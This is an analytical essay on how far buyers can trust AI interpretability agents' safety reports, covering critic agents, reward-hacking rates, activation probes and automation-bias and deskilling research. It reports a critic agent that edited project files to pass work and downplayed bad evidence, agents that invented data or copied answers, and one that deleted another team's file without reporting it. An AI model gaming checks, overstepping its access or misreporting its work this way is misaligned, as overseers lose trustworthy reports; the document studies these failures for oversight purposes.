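MechEvalAgent is a critic that runs the code, so its results give a rough idea of how many problems such a critic can catch. It caught 77 percent of the problems that human experts had found. If 23 in 100 reports contained an unjustified conclusion and a critic caught 77 percent of them, about 5 would remain. But the 77 percent figure covers problems of all kinds and may not hold for unjustified conclusions. The critic also had some of the same faults as the agents it was reviewing. In early runs it sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it played down bad evidence when the instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files.

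Silico has since turned this experience into a product. Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that it has several advantages over an ordinary coding agent: the handwritten prompts, access to the code behind each result, infrastructure for very large models, and the ability to stay coherent through long projects. He didn't list critics, though Silico may well use them. Access to the code addresses invisible errors most directly, because a user can look for the 20 examples or the missing ablation study. When the host asked what researchers should learn now, Balsam recommended debugging, separating signal from noise, and knowing when to push back against an agent, which are the skills the clinic company hoped it could do without.

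A buyer can get some protection by repeating the work. Goodfire suggested giving several agents the same question and treating agreement among them as a form of replication. This would expose errors that vary from run to run, such as a bug or a lucky result. It would be less effective against errors that the agents share, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same plausible guess.

### When the auditor cheats

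Misleading reports can also come from reward hacking, not just optimism or carelessness. An agent that invents data to finish its task is reward hacking, and so is a critic that edits files to justify a pass. The models behind interpretability agents differ widely in how often they do this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, is a public record of how 20 models behave in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

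The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Silico uses only models from those two companies. This is reassuring, but even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an audit consisted of 50 tasks, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the agent would have a 33 percent chance of cheating at least once. At 8 percent, the rate Gray Swan found for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, that chance would be 98 percent. Many such instances would be harmless. However, Gray Swan did not test interpretability work, and agents might cheat more often in research, where they have fewer tests to pass and more freedom to decide that they are done. The clinic company can ask which model its tool runs on, and should ask again after an update.

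### Probes for a known fault

Interpretability has a better record when people decide in advance what to look for. In September 2026, a team of 18 researchers at Goodfire reported that it could detect reward hacking from a model's activations. They started with simple, artificial examples of code and calculated a direction

v = (average activations when cheating) − (average activations when honest).

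The more strongly a new activation points along v, the more it resembles cheating. To find out what v meant, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another described an AI system that hid information it would need later. A reader with no training can see what these passages have in common.

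Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. Probes of the models' internals caught cases that another AI model had missed when it read their written reasoning, and the probes generalized well beyond their training examples. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal something that its words do not. A buyer could also check this kind of claim, because cheating usually leaves traces. If the probe flags a run, an engineer can open the transcript and see whether the model copied the answers.

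The rarer a fault is, the less a buyer can trust each alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe flags 90 percent of runs that involve cheating (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of runs that don't (its false-alarm rate). If half of all runs involve cheating, 90 percent of its alarms will be right. If 1 percent do, only about 8 percent will be right. A probe that works very well on models that cheat constantly could therefore give the owner of a better-behaved model mostly false alarms.

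Silico has also produced measurable successes of this kind. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that during a one-day event, Goodfire's staff used it to build classifiers that outperformed existing ones at detecting dangerous biology in protein models, and to remove half of some models' parameters without loss of performance. Experts ran these projects, but the results had scores that did not depend on an agent's opinion of its own work.

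The clinic company could do the same by ordering a probe for halting English and counting its errors on messages of both kinds, matched for length. Even if the probe did well, the engineers would have to correct the grammar in some messages to see whether the rankings change.

Probes could in principle also monitor the interpretability agent for signs that it was cheating on the audit. But they would need access to the agent's own activations, and Silico's agent runs on closed models whose developers do not normally share activations.

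## Whether readers without expertise notice a wrong result

A wrong report does little harm if someone at the clinic company notices the mistake before acting on it. The medical director and the three engineers would have to catch it without any background in interpretability. Psychologists study a similar problem by giving people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

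### Wrong alarms and wrong silence

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 such experiments and distinguished two errors. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong suggestion without checking it. The clinic company would do this if the report falsely blamed informal writing and the engineers retrained a sound model to remove its influence. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. The company would make one if it switched the model on after the report left out halting English.

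When a tool reports no problems, a missed problem matters more than a false alarm, because it leaves the engineers no finding to test. It also seems harder to notice. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) found that people in visual search experiments had more trouble when the machine had missed a target than when it had raised a false alarm. Using a machine that misses something can even be worse than having no machine. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier research on software that helps people find cancers in mammograms, which showed that people miss more cancers when the software fails.

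A machine's output can also make people more confident in a judgment without giving them a new reason for it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. Some kept their classification and changed only their confidence in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, which the paper calls "passive reassurance". A report that finds no problems could easily have this effect on a manager who already hoped the model was fine.

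Relying on a system's silence isn't always a mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* defines the weak form of the bias as following a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. In the strong form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The clinic company has too few old messages in halting English to show that the report is wrong. If the medical director believes a clean report, the cause may be a lack of other evidence, which warnings about automation bias would not fix.

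### Charts that data scientists could not explain

The closest experiment to the clinic company's situation is in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), though its subjects were data scientists. Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed and observed 11 of them at a large technology company as they used one of two popular interpretability tools. They used the tools on models that predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000. (Harmanpreet Kaur, the lead author, is not the Kaur who calculated the strength of red-team results.)

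Six participants had charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = g₁(age) + g₂(education) + g₃(hours worked) + …

Each contribution depends on one input, so the tool can draw it as a curve. The other five had SHAP, which explains a more complicated model by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Neither tool examines activations, but both produce the sort of chart a packaged report might contain.

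The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate careless handling of missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. They then asked participants about each problem area and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion and for any call for more testing.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
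|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 applied to current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

The questions about the last two problems nearly gave the answer away. Participants made 11 of 44 possible detections (25%) of the four faults hidden in the data, although each question directed them to the right input. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and reasoned that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

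Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them false charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they were about as confident in the explanations as everyone else and no more likely to voice suspicion or call the model unready for deployment. Across the whole survey, 18.3 percent gave the model a low rating for deployment, 14.2 percent gave it a neutral one, and about two-thirds were in favor.

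Few participants could explain the charts they had seen. Every chart had an axis showing a score, which a tutorial explained. Depending on the chart, 1.9 to 5.6 percent of participants described the score accurately, and about half misunderstood it completely. Many justified deployment by intuition, and some said they would ask a customer to trust their judgment. Others made up stories to fit the charts. One participant with four years' experience saw false charts and reported no red flags "as confirmed by the explanations". Some participants expected the tools to check for unfair outcomes automatically, which no interpretability tool could do at the time.

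This is fairly strong evidence that people who build models can misread a report about one. The clinic company's engineers would have more at stake than survey participants who spent about 44 minutes for a $20 gift card, and they could run their own tests. Participants who had used machine learning for longer also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy. Even so, the engineers' confidence in their reading would be poor evidence that they had understood the report.

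A more recent study suggests that people with no technical training can notice when a model is biased. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested 818 non-experts on six kinds of chart explaining a model's decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. When the model was biased, people who understood the model better trusted it less, because they were more likely to see the bias. Charts that explicitly showed each input's influence helped people detect the bias. If the clinic company's report plainly showed that grammatical mistakes lowered a message's rank, the medical director would probably object.

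Kaufman and colleagues tested whether people could see a bias that the charts revealed. A reader who can do that may still fail to notice that a chart is wrong or leaves the bias out. The researchers also found that a change in the design could make the same biased model look less biased, and that people then trusted it more, with little effect on how well they understood it. A vendor that chose its charts by asking customers which ones gave them confidence could hide faults without meaning to.

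### Moles and melanomas

Interpretability agents usually explain their findings in fluent prose, which may persuade readers more than a chart would. The best test of this is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system, which was wrong about two of them.

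Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation. The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
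| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The gains and losses grew together, whereas a useful explanation would increase the gains and reduce the losses by helping people tell good advice from bad. In every row, the AI has to be right a little more than 60 percent of the time for people to benefit on average. For the language model, the break-even point is 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1), or 61 percent. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging its advice.

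The language model seldom invented symptoms and more often applied real medical criteria to ambiguous features. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is worrying for readers of interpretability reports, since a feature label such as "communication style" would fit almost any model that sorts messages.

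The study also shows how better average accuracy can hide a loss, since most of the improvement came from harmless moles. Suppose the clinic company's staff gained and lost as much accuracy as the people who read the language model's explanations, and used the stronger tool from the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity of 58 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The tool's reports would be correct for 90 percent of sound models, and the staff would become about 10 points more accurate on those. The reports would be correct for only 58 percent of faulty models, and the staff would become about 1 point less accurate on those. With a sensitivity of 35.5 percent, the staff would become about 9 points less accurate on faulty models. Figures from moles may not apply to audits, but a tool could well make its readers more accurate overall and worse at recognizing a faulty model.

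### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice had little effect on their accuracy. Doctors who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence improved most, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for those who also read a language model's explanation.

Both results are weaker than they sound. Without help, the doctors' first answer was right in only 11.5 percent of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. The difference between 25.8 and 17.7 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

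A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence. The students were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI and got the hard cases wrong would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill.

Still, lead author Orson Xu gives a plausible account in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*: experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for people with less experience it may become "part of the evidence that convinces them". The medical director would read a claim about symptoms as an expert but a claim about activations as a beginner.

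Experts can also follow bad advice in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
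|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible. A buyer who tries a tool on a few easy questions before relying on it would be primed in much the same way.

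Experience helped mainly against errors of commission. According to Romeo and Conti, the less experienced radiologists more often accepted a suggestion that wrongly raised the level of suspicion, but all three groups made similar numbers of errors of omission. A specialist's signature on a clean report may therefore not solve the problem, because the specialist might be good at rejecting false findings but no better than others at noticing what the agent missed.

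In other experiments, experience gave readers more protection against wrong results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. The experiment was small, and these figures concern false alarms, where experience seems to help most.

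Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias or over-reliance on AI, with 19,774 participants in all. They conclude that professional experience is the most important protection, and that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Because the review covers only studies that address these problems, it can't show how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary work.

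Three of the studies found no automation bias. Instead, people mostly followed advice that agreed with what they already thought. In one experiment on whether to renew teachers' contracts, participants were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. If this is the main mechanism, whether a wrong result gets noticed depends largely on who reads the safety report. The medical director suspects a bias and may question a clean result, but a manager keen to launch the model has less reason to.

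Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with an AI system's help. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a lot relied on it sensibly, and those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. The clinic company's engineers, who know models but not interpretability, may be in that last group.

### What helps a reader

People rely less on wrong advice if they have to think before they can use it. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the AI's advice with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. But people found these designs more demanding and liked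 them less, so a vendor that competes on ease of use has little reason to offer them.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't always work. Xu and colleagues found that the order made no difference to people's final accuracy, although showing a language model's explanation first increased the share of doctors who deferred to the model by 19 percentage points. In another experiment, some people who decided first clung to their own answer, while others trusted the AI too much after its answer matched theirs.

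The clinic company could adopt this remedy without the vendor's help. Before anyone opens the report, the engineers could write halting and fluent versions of fifty messages, compare the rankings, and record what they think the report should contain. If the rankings differ and the report shows no problem, they will know something is wrong. They can't do the same for a hidden loyalty, because they have no way to judge for themselves whether one exists.

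The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. In RSNA's account of the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output. But Xu and colleagues' simplest display gave the AI's confidence, and lay people who saw it still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. An error rate from a test with known answers may be more useful, because it is based on the tool's past results rather than its own estimate of whether its latest answer is right.

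Warnings seem to help a little. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that it helped to tell people that detection software makes mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues similarly found that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could be wrong. But in another experiment, negative information about AI made no significant difference to 92 radiologists. These findings matter for the EU AI Act's awareness requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address overreliance caused by the system's design and the context in which people use it.

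Dratsch also suggests making people feel accountable for their decisions, but Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasizing responsibility did not lead people to check more. Requiring the medical director to sign the report would settle who is to blame but might not help the director find an error.

Training works best when it concerns the subject of the decision. Among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice. Forty students evaluating loans relied less on wrong predictions when researchers gave them facts about lending. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could not say what their tool's charts meant, even after a tutorial on the tool. A short course on autoencoders might even move the engineers further into the overconfident middle group. They would probably gain more from learning to test a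 finding, and the medical director would probably gain more from seeing examples of how language affects triage.

An employer could also slip known errors into the work to see whether people catch them. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest experiment is by Nourani and colleagues, who varied whether 116 people first saw an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what it could do.

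A vendor could apply this result by starting its training for buyers with a report that missed a planted fault. This would make buyers more skeptical, though they might then ignore some real warnings. The training would probably still benefit buyers whose main danger is trusting a clean report too much.

### One report and several signatures

None of these experiments tested people reading a finished safety report about a language model. Even the data scientists in the 2020 study worked with charts of a simple model's predictions, and they could consult a description of the data.

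The largest difference is probably the evidence available to the reader. A radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but the clinic company's staff have only the agent's account of experiments they did not watch. Without the code or the underlying results, they could not detect two of the four agent errors described earlier, including a correlation calculated from only the first 20 examples. In this respect, the experiments with human readers overestimate how often staff would notice a wrong result, because a careful participant could have caught the errors.

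The clinic company also gets slower feedback than a radiologist, who may learn from a biopsy whether a reading was right. The company might never learn that its model had ranked some patients too low. Its engineers may also trust an interpretability agent because they have had good results from coding agents, whose work they can check by running it. Romeo and Conti describe research by Duan and colleagues suggesting that people transfer trust from one AI system to another more readily than from one person to another.

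*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026) points out that research on people and AI often consists of short, single-session experiments, which don't capture how trust changes. This limits what they can show about a company that uses a tool for years, but it matters less for the first report, which leads to a single decision. The company could make that decision better than people did in the laboratory, because it can take a week. In several experiments, people with more time were less influenced by the AI's suggestion.

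Several people may also have to approve the decision, and how much this helps depends partly on whether they read the report independently. Suppose each of three readers has a 25 percent chance of noticing an error, about the rate at which the data scientists found the hidden faults. If they read independently, the chance that at least one will notice is 58 percent. But if the second reader skims because the first has signed, and the third because two have signed, the chance may stay close to 25 percent. The clinic company could ask all three to write down their doubts before they discuss the report, which would take each of them perhaps an hour.

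Researchers could test this by giving engineers and managers a realistic report with a planted error and having half of them write down their own predictions before reading it. If a quarter of readers notice the error without writing predictions and half notice it after writing them, an experiment with about 58 readers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

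## Whether relying on the tool erodes the skill to question it

After a few years with the tool, the clinic company's staff might be better at questioning its reports because they have read so many, or worse because they have stopped trying.

An organization can lose a skill or never acquire it. A profession can also end up training fewer people because tools do the work on which beginners used to learn. Research on deskilling mostly concerns the loss of existing skills, but the clinic company's engineers have no interpretability skills to lose. "Never-skilling" is a better word for their situation. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, applies the term to doctors who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics.

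The company has other skills it could lose. Its engineers can build a test set and compare pairs of messages, and a nurse who rereads low-ranked messages every week learns what the model tends to get wrong. They would need these skills to question a report, and they will practice them less if clean reports make the work seem unnecessary. The evidence on deskilling therefore matters for these skills.

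### The hardest part of the job

The classic argument about automation and skill comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper describes industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a person watches it. The person has to notice when the computer fails and perhaps take over. Failures tend to come when something unusual is happening, so taking over requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But an operator who only watches gets no practice at running it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. After enough time just watching, an expert may perform like a beginner.

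Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience.

Even highly motivated people can't keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so industrial plants install alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A medical director who has to tick "report reviewed" on a form every month could easily do so without taking in the report.

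Even with practice, an operator can't check each decision a computer makes. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the computer's work, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator can only judge, at a higher level, whether the results are acceptable.

Some of this depends on speed. A plant operator may have minutes to act, while the clinic company can take a week over a report and run its own tests. The point about practice applies better. The operators of the first automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge feared that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. The clinic company is worse off in one respect, because its engineers resemble those later operators from the first day.

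Bainbridge also suggests that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get so few chances to intervene. If 99% of a tool's reports were right, the engineers might read its reports for years without learning what a wrong one looks like.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from four Polish medical centers. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Its use then depended on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the software arrived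 and the three months after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

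The software may not have caused the drop. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it or go without it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In a comment that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished from its British counterpart, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload might explain the drop. Rates also fell most at the centers where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

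The 25.3 percent rate on days with the software is harder to explain. It was lower than the doctors' rate before they had any software, although such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points in randomized trials. The workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection on days both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Their data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

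Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the software. If so, they lost attention more than ability, and attention might recover faster. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people using such software moved their eyes less, as if waiting for it to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

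A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that detection without the software held steady among 4,712 matched patients. It followed one center for three years after the center installed similar software in half of its rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The same team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) suggests that the good detectors may have learned from the software, but concedes that the studies so far differ too much for a definitive conclusion. I would not put much weight on either study alone, and together they don't settle whether using the software weakens or strengthens doctors' own detection skills.

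A clearer case of loss, over a longer period, comes from a single company. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets. The accountants had relied on the software for more than ten years, and *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The researchers' later analysis of the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), adds that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss while it is happening. The accountants' work presumably looked fine while the software ran. If the clinic company's engineers became worse at testing their model, they too might find out only when they needed that skill.

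### Learning with an AI's help

The best evidence on how relying on AI affects learning a new skill comes from a randomized trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

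The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent and those without it 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill people need to supervise an AI. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how the engineers had used the assistant, and found six patterns.

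| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two and ended up handing over all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find errors and check their code | 4 | 24% |

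The groups are tiny, and weaker programmers may have relied on the assistant more, so the table doesn't prove that one way of working teaches better than another. But the last row is worrying, because the engineers who had the AI do their checking learned the least and were also slow. An engineer at the clinic company who wonders whether a finding is right will be tempted to ask the interpretability agent, which is much the same as having the AI do the checking.

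Anthropic's explanation is that the engineers without AI made more mistakes and learned by fixing them. A packaged tool hides nearly all such mistakes from its users. The clinic company's engineers would not see the agent steer a feature too hard and get gibberish, so they would not learn what that failure looks like.

However, the trial compares people who did a task with AI to people who did it by hand. Without a packaged tool, the clinic company's engineers would probably not study their model's activations at all, so using the tool may not erode their interpretability skill and might even teach them a little. The danger is that after a year of reports, they or their managers will overestimate what they have learned. The trial also tested people within minutes of the task, so it didn't measure what they would know after a year.

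More recent evidence is mostly self-reported by programmers. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as a problem. Yet 19 of the 20 people interviewed for the same study said they built up their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, 15 of them by asking the AI for explanations. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could verify what the program did but not the code itself. The clinic company would be in a similar position with a report, because it can check what its model does to pairs of messages but not how the agent reached its conclusions.

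### What experienced users bring to the charts

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. All of them had charts from SHAP, an interpretability tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The study comes from the group of Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the 2020 experiment with faulty data.

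The experts started with the data. They asked what the model was for, formed hypotheses about which passengers would survive, and used SHAP to test those hypotheses. When they doubted a chart, they compared it with what they knew about the subject or checked it with their own code. The novices moved quickly to the charts and treated them as the truth. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and thought a single prediction confirmed this. In fact women survived far more often, which the novice could have checked by counting names on the passenger list.

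The experts knew how data goes wrong, what a plausible answer would look like, and how to get the same answer by another route. This knowledge was mostly not about SHAP, and several of them complained that they didn't understand how it calculated its values. Using SHAP does not by itself teach what they knew, because a person can read its charts without opening the data.

The novices nevertheless did slightly better on a quiz about the model, averaging 80.9 percent to the experts' 74.2. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck, but it suggests that a quiz on a report's contents would be a poor test of whether someone can question it. The novices had studied the charts more closely, which helped them on the quiz. Expertise also had drawbacks. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly told them apart.

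Naqvi and colleagues saw each person once, for a little over an hour, so they did not follow anyone from novice to expert. They noticed that novices misread the more complicated charts at first but became more accurate by the end of the session. They had asked everyone to think aloud, which may have helped more than the tool did. At the clinic company, an engineer could explain each finding to a colleague before accepting it, which would take perhaps an hour per report.

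The study's first call for participants brought in 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Almost all had also rated their own knowledge highly. A company that wants to know whether its staff can still judge a report should watch them do it without help, because test scores and self-ratings are weak evidence of that ability.

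### What kind of debt a signed report creates

Goodfire calls the backlog of agents' work that no human has reviewed "validation debt" and distinguishes two kinds. Debt is deep when agents write a program so complicated that people can no longer understand it. People then have to use agents to fix or extend the program, which makes it even harder to understand. An agent's unread experiment is shallow debt, because researchers can carry on with related work in the meantime.

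This distinction is reasonable for a research laboratory. If nobody at Goodfire has checked an agent's claim about a feature, the claim can stay in a notebook until somebody needs it. The clinic company's report also starts out unchecked, but the medical director signs it and the company switches the model on. A few months later, the company may add ten clinics because the first ones went well, and the next report may cover only what has changed since the last one. Each decision rests on a result that nobody reviewed, and becomes harder to reverse.

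A signed safety report therefore starts as shallow debt and becomes deep as people build on it. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose each report has a 5 percent chance of containing an unjustified conclusion, independently of the others. A fifth report that relies on the previous four then has about a 23 percent chance of being unsound or relying on one that is. The clinic company's staff can't review their backlog at all, whereas Goodfire's researchers could review theirs if they found the time.

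The company can limit its reliance on unchecked approvals by giving each one an expiry date and saving the exact model, the inputs and the agent's code so that an outsider could review the work later. It can also bar new reports from citing old ones as evidence. These precautions require few resources and no interpretability skills.

### Fewer beginners

If agents do the routine experiments, fewer people may learn interpretability by doing them. The early signs come from programming. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior developers about how AI had changed their learning. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors now asked AI how to write a piece of code instead of asking senior colleagues. They still asked those colleagues about business rules and the design of the whole system. Most said they learned faster but less deeply. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants,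 told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations well without hands-on experience.

A shortage of experts would take years to become visible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people can competently review interpretability work, and that each year 10 percent of them leave and 50 newcomers replace them. If tools cut the number of newcomers to 25 a year, the field will eventually shrink to about 250 people. But after five years it will still have about 400, and few buyers will have noticed anything wrong.

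Accessible tools may instead draw people into interpretability who would never have tried it, as the browser-based version of PatchLens drew non-experts into writing their own prompts. There seem to be no figures yet on whether packaged tools are making the field larger or smaller. This matters to the clinic company because it will never have its own expert and so depends on other people continuing to train experts.

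### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills without regret. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not cope when something went wrong, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen, which has made the old skill less important.

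van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in a reply to the Polish study, published under the same title. When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may practice that part less and attend to something else, such as inspecting the hidden folds of the bowel. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the software is missing or misleading. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, who worked on the accounting case, puts the danger where workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

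These cases suggest that an organization can safely lose a skill, or never acquire it, if it can detect the tool's failures and respond to them without that skill. A surgeon can see that a patient is bleeding, but an interpretability tool that misses a fault produces a clean report that looks the same as a correct one.

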